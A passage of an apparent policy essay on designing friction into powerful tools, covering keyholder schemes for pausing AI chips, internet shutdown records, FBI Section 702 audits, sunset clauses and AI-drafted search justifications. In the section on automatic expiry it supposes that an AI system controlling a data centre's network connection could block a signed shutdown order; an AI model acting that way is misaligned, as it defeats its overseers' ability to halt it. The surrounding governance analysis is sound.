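The probabilities will also depend on the target, since a keyholder may be much more willing to shut down a rival country's data centres than its own. Buterin's design reduces this problem because a keyholder's own country would lose its chips too. However, an international body with no AI chips would lose very little.

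If chips need signatures to keep running, requiring more signatures makes a shutdown easier to trigger. Chips that need three of five signatures stop when three keyholders refuse, but chips that need all five stop when one refuses. Requiring all five looks like the strictest rule, but it carries a 41% risk of an unjustified shutdown.

### Internet shutdowns as a precedent

Governments have long ordered another kind of shutdown, in which internet providers cut off a region or a whole country, or block services such as WhatsApp. The campaign group Access Now recorded 221 of these shutdowns in 2019 and 201 in 2022 (Internet Society, *Internet shutdowns in 2023*), then 289 in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). The number of countries affected grew from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025 (The Wire, *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge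 of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*). Better monitoring may explain part of the increase.

Governments usually justify internet shutdowns by citing national security or public safety, but some now use them to stop pupils cheating in exams. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) counts 17 exam-related shutdowns in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. Rosson and Anthonio count only 11 in 2025 because they treat each exam period as one shutdown. Six of those were in Iraq, where they covered 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 in the Kurdistan region. Iraq has imposed exam shutdowns every year since 2016, and Syria has continued to impose them since the Assad government fell. It is unclear whether they prevent cheating, since pupils can still cheat by phone with a hidden earpiece.

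A shutdown can also target a company. In February 2025 Iraqi authorities cut off Korek Telecom's internet services, citing unpaid debts and regulatory violations. The company said the real reason was political. In Russia, the government justified widespread disruptions as a defence against drones, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* says many were in areas without drone attacks.

In the Internet Society's data, 70.8% of internet shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. But the blocks on particular services that are still in force have lasted a median of more than 900 days. Regional shutdowns also tend to last longer than national ones, which the Internet Society attributes to the fact that they do less economic and reputational damage. Up to the end of 2025, the longest national shutdown lasted 102 days, compared with about 819 days for the one in Ethiopia's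 Tigray region.

This partly supports Buterin's rule against selective shutdowns, since governments seem to tolerate a shutdown for longer when most of the country is unaffected. Iran is an important exception. It cut off the whole country on 8 January 2026 because of protests, and later apparently kept the shutdown in place because of American and Israeli airstrikes. The shutdown was still in force when the Internet Society published its report in August.

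### What courts and rules changed

Courts have ruled against internet shutdowns without ending them. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, declared shutdowns in Senegal unlawful, in its fourth such case since 2020. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that indefinite shutdowns were unconstitutional, according to GlobeChart's *Internet Shutdowns*. Yet a shutdown in Jammu and Kashmir that began in August 2019 lasted more than 550 days, into 2021. India imposed 65 shutdowns in 2025, and a ban on indefinite shutdowns doesn't prevent a government from ordering many short ones.

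Indian law also requires the government to publish its shutdown orders, which at least gives people something to challenge. By contrast, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio recorded in 2025. Bangladesh has proposed banning shutdowns "under any circumstance". A ban goes further than friction, and AI policy could hardly adopt one without giving up the emergency switch.

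Partial restrictions are harder to detect than full shutdowns. Togo slowed its internet from nine in the morning until midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, which made it practically useless. A modest slowdown of AI chips would be even harder to detect, because the owner might blame faulty equipment. Any throttling mechanism should therefore show the owner its current setting and record every change.

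### An easy pause and a hard extension

The record of internet shutdowns suggests that a designer should make it much harder to extend a shutdown than to start one. A law covering large AI data centres could split the power like this:

1. Any two of five keyholders can pause a named data centre for 72 hours. They must give a written reason.
2. Four of the five must approve an extension, which can last up to 30 days and must rest on the same reason.
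3. The chips restart automatically when the time runs out, unless four keyholders approve another extension.

With the probabilities used above, 99.95% of justified requests for a pause and 8.1% of unjustified ones would succeed. But an unjustified extension would have only a 0.05% chance of approval, so nearly all unjustified pauses would end after three days. Requiring an extension to have the same reason as the original pause would have forced a government in Iran's position to make a new case when its reason changed from protests to airstrikes.

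Even a 72-hour pause of 100,000 chips would cost $18 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, and a pause just before a product launch or an election could do the target much more harm. The law could make the keyholders' governments pay compensation if a court later found the pause unjustified. That would make them more careful, though it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

Two hostile keyholders could also order one pause after another, much as Iraq repeats its two-hour disruptions. Allowing only one easy pause per data centre every 90 days would limit the lost time to about 12 days a year. If a second emergency arose within the 90 days, four keyholders would have to approve the pause.

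Automatic expiry of a pause is awkward to build because a chip has to stop when its licence runs out but start again when a pause runs out. A chip that runs by default and stops only when it receives a signed order would restart on time. But its owner, or an AI system that controlled the network connection, could block the order.

One solution is for the keyholders' computers to issue a new licence automatically every day. A pause would stop the licences for 72 hours, after which they would resume unless four keyholders had approved an extension. Blocking the connection would then only make the chips stop sooner. But anyone who disabled the licensing computers could shut down every data centre without the keyholders' approval.

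The keyholders also can't protect a data centre from the government of the country it is in, which can cut off the electricity or send the police. In June 2026 the American government used only a letter to make Anthropic withdraw its models. A law could require governments to follow the keyholders' procedure when ordering an AI shutdown, with no other way allowed, but it would bind only the governments that adopted it. The split design is therefore better at preventing a foreign government from abusing remote access to chips than at restraining the government of the country where the chips are.

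Letting a shutdown expire is most dangerous when the shutdown was justified. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing an extension, 8.1% of justified extensions will fail, and a dangerous model could be running again after three days. Instead of allowing a full restart, the law could limit the chips to a fifth of their normal speed for another week, to give investigators more time. This limit would also need a fixed end, because keyholders might otherwise keep the chips throttled for months and argue that they had not shut anything down.

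## Testing the friction and keeping it in place

Approval forms, split keys and automatic expiry can look convincing in a design document and still fail after a few years of use. The people who run the tool have little reason to check whether these safeguards still work, so someone else has to test them regularly. The people hindered by the friction will sooner or later ask for its removal, so it also needs protection from them.

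### A yearly check

An auditor should start by writing down the scope that the legislature or the contract approved: the tool's purposes, whom it covers, who may use it, which data it holds and for how long. The same page should list each friction and who has the power to change it. The page has to be based on the original law or contract, because an auditor who describes current practice instead will treat earlier creep as normal.

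The auditor can then compare that page with the tool's records.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Uses by purpose | An exception, or the category "other", grows faster than the main purpose | A new kind of case |
| Uses by user | A few accounts make most of the searches | A specialist team |
| People covered | The number rises although the law hasn't changed | Cheaper computing has pushed more companies over a fixed threshold |
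| Records released, compared with logged searches | More records leave the database than the searches explain | Backups and maintenance |
| Refusals, compared with approvals | No refusals, or no record of them | Careful applicants |
| Waiting time for proper uses | Urgent requests wait for weeks, or staff abandon them | Too few reviewers |

Total usage figures can obscure the first sign of mission creep. The FBI's totals for 2025, for example, obscured an almost tenfold rise in searches for evidence that prosecutors may owe to defendants.

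Counting by user helps separate one person's habit from a general problem. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched the FBI's Section 702 data in the year to April 2025. They made 9,089 searches about Americans, an average of about four to six each, so an account with 300 would be worth checking. When reviewers examined searches that staff had labelled as about foreigners, they found that 43 of the 149 faulty ones came from one person who had been clearing out spam.

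### Finding what the count leaves out

Unlogged searches will not appear in any of these counts, so the auditor needs a second count from a log that the search software does not control. If the database released 12,000 records and the logged searches returned only 9,000, staff got the other 3,000 without a logged search. The auditor can also plant a fake record and ask a tester with an ordinary account to try to reach it without giving a reason. This would probably have exposed the FBI's participants filter much sooner. The Justice Department's lawyers could not run such a test, because they can only watch FBI staff use the system.

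Labelling errors can also suggest that staff are avoiding the friction. Suppose staff run 9,000 searches about foreigners and 1,000 about Americans, and accidentally mislabel 1% of each. They will label 90 foreigners as Americans and 10 Americans as foreigners, so most of the errors will create extra work for them. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabelled FBI searches, and over 90% of the errors labelled Americans as foreigners, which removed their protections. This doesn't prove that staff were cheating, because the real mix of searches may have been different and many of the errors came from large batches, in which one wrong label affects many searches. By 2022 and 2023 most of the errors were on the cautious side, with foreigners labelled as Americans.

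A count of zero can be suspicious too. The FBI once reported that in three months it had made no searches about Americans solely for evidence of a crime, which the surveillance court said "strains credulity".

### Refusals and delays

As with American wiretap orders, a low refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. One witness recalled that the FBI's deputy director had refused "two or three" sensitive searches, but he had also sent some requests back to be narrowed. A useful record would therefore count approved, narrowed, refused and withdrawn requests separately.

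The auditor can test reviewers by mixing some improper requests in with the real ones, with a safeguard that stops the test searches from running. A reviewer who catches half of all improper requests has a 0.1% chance of approving ten in a row. Even a conscientious reviewer can miss something obvious. In one case, an FBI employee stated on the form that seven searches concerned the news media and needed the deputy director's approval. The lawyer approved them without pointing out that this approval was missing, and the employee ran them.

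Waiting times should include requests that staff gave up on, and the auditor should report the slowest proper requests as well as the average. Delay can also interact with other rules, such as time limits on approvals. FBI approvals expire after at most 180 days, and two sensitive searches broke the rules because staff relied on expired approvals.

The auditors need protection as well. The FBI's internal audit office had three employees and three contractors for its national security work, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that their office would become part of another division and lose its senior post, and the head of the office resigned the next month. The Inspector General found the team diligent and competent, but an agency can still weaken a safeguard by leaving posts empty, which attracts less attention than changing a rule.

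### When strict limits get the blame

The main objection to deliberate friction is that the people it hinders will have it removed. They usually have more expertise and persistence than the people it protects. Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay describes how this happened in Sweden. Legislators accepted a new power because it came with strict limits, and the government later argued that those limits made the power ineffective.

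The 2007 act on preventive surveillance required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime such as terrorism. Legislators presented this as a safeguard, because belonging to a suspect organisation would not be enough. An evaluation later found the test hard to meet. Evidence of a future crime was rare, and when the Security Service had it, it usually justified an ordinary criminal investigation instead. In 2015 legislators changed the test to a "significant risk". This made membership matter again, because if the organisation posed such a risk, it was enough that the person might be likely to support it.

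Signals intelligence followed a similar course. When the police gained the power to direct this collection in 2013, they were not allowed to receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government later called this impractical, because the intelligence agency would have had to stop reporting to the police once suspicions of a planned terrorist attack were strong enough for them to open an investigation. In 2019 the government replaced this limit with a restriction on use, so the police may now receive the intelligence but may not use it in criminal investigations.

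Both complaints were reasonable, so this kind of rollback is hard to resist. Naarttijärvi adds that such changes are often too technical to attract much public interest. A designer can at least decide in advance what evidence would justify loosening a limit, such as a list of proper requests that the limit blocked and what happened as a result. A law could also require anyone who removes a friction to replace it with another of similar strength.

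The FBI's approval rule shows why the waiting times matter. Several witnesses wanted lawyers to share the work of approving searches with trained supervisors, while others said the lawyers caused no undue delay. The FBI decided to keep the lawyers for the time being. The Inspector General advised it to run a monitored pilot if it reconsidered, which is good advice for any proposed rollback.

Rollback is not inevitable. Germany's toll-data ban survived three attempts to lift it, and Swedish agencies lost the power to approve their own metadata requests after a ruling by the European Union's highest court. Each limit depended on an institution the police did not control.

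### Buying the data instead

An agency can also leave the friction in place and get the information elsewhere. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell this data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it generally does not cover brokers.

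The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it bought location data and did not think it needed a warrant. Its staff needed internal permission to search the American data, which the agency had granted five times in two and a half years. That is light use, but the agency had set the rule itself and could change it without asking anyone.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted purchases by its state and local agencies in 2025. Federal law still had no general ban in November 2026. That month, a campaigner quoted in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) called it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew Section 702 without one.

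A fall in searches is weak evidence of restraint if nobody has checked the agency's contracts for purchases of similar data. An AI regulator that needs a judge's approval to open a cloud company's logs might instead buy customer data from a market-research firm. The law should require the same approval for buying information as for searching with the official tool.

### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless its supporters win a new vote, so opponents only have to block that vote. Two American surveillance powers have expired under such clauses, but neither ended completely on its expiry date.

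Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the surveillance court. It expired on 15 March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. A savings clause let the FBI keep using it in investigations that had begun before that date, and for earlier offences. The clause had no end date, so the FBI could go on using the power for years in an old investigation. For new cases, the FBI went back to an older law that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire companies.

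Section 702 had a longer record of renewals. Congress extended it in 2012 without substantive changes, in 2018 with new rules on searches, and in 2024 with the approval rule for searches about Americans. The deadlines gave Congress regular opportunities to add friction, although it also used the 2024 renewal to widen the programme. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reported that in April 2026 legislators who wanted a warrant requirement held out against a longer renewal, and Congress extended the deadline by only ten days. A later extension ran until 12 June.

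Section 702 lapsed that day, for the first time since 2008. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The immediate cause of the lapse therefore had little to do with how the programme worked.

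Collection continued anyway. The surveillance court had approved the programme's yearly certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and instructions to companies remain in force until they expire, as does the court's oversight. In 2008 the court reached the same conclusion about similar wording in an earlier law. It was less clear whether agencies could add new targets, a question that Defense One (2026) raised in June.

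The government can therefore keep collecting for up to 278 days after the lapse. From 17 March 2027 it would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Covering almost 350,000 targets would take about 960 applications a day for a year, so most of the programme would have to stop.

This delay weakens the sunset, but it may have helped the reformers. Civil liberties groups could argue that Congress had time to debate a warrant requirement because the lapse would not immediately cut off the agencies' access to intelligence.

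Supporters want to renew Section 702 before a new Congress takes office in January. Senator Mike Rounds has proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes and used in 2023 to extend the same power for a few months. Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter, warned that waiting until next year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Demand Progress and 26 other groups oppose using the defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still treats it as open.

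A designer could strengthen a sunset by ending every existing authorisation 60 days after the power expires and by requiring a separate vote on renewal. The safeguards should last at least as long as the power. Under the 2024 Act, however, the Justice Department's duty to check every search about an American was due to end by 20 April 2026, while collection can continue for almost eleven months after that date.

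### When software writes the reasons

AI can weaken friction without anyone changing a rule. The FBI's Query Assistant, the training tool that scores proposed searches, asks users to explain why a search is justified. According to the Inspector General's report, the tool's developers were exploring machine learning to help users write justifications that comply with the rules. The tool was still in development, so nobody could test its effect. Some FBI witnesses feared it would instead discourage searches, because staff might give up on a proper one that it scored as high-risk.

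Automatic drafting would probably have the opposite effect. If software drafts the fifteen-minute form from the earlier example and the user spends thirty seconds checking it, 100,000 forms would take about 830 hours instead of 25,000, and all 100,000 searches that the form used to deter would become worth making.

The written reasons would also become less useful as evidence if software suggested them. Software trained on approved requests is unlikely to have suggested "ICE", the reason that exposed the immigration searches in Flock's network. An agency that wants help with forms could let software catch misspelled names but require users to write the facts themselves.

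Other kinds of friction hold up better.

| Friction | What cheap AI changes | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Drafting takes seconds | The user approves text without reading it |
| Another person's consent | Requests become cheap, but the reviewer's time does not | The reviewer is overwhelmed or lets software decide |
| Delay | Nothing, if the waiting time is fixed | Users start many requests at once |
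| Money for each use | Nothing, if the price is a fee | The agency gets a bigger budget |
| Deletion | The deleted records stay unavailable | The agency buys or infers similar information |

A lawyer who spends five minutes on each of those 100,000 forms would need more than 8,300 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The agency would then have to hire more lawyers, drop most of the searches or let software approve them. If software both writes and approves the requests, very little friction is left. A fixed limit on the number of requests each reviewer may approve in a day would make it harder for the agency to hand approval over to software quietly.

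AI could also help the auditors. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the FBI explore machine learning to supplement its manual audits, and Congress later ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring. Software could read the reasons users give for millions of searches, too many for a human team, and flag identical wording or a sudden change in one user's searches. This would still require a complete log and a person outside the agency to follow up on the findings.
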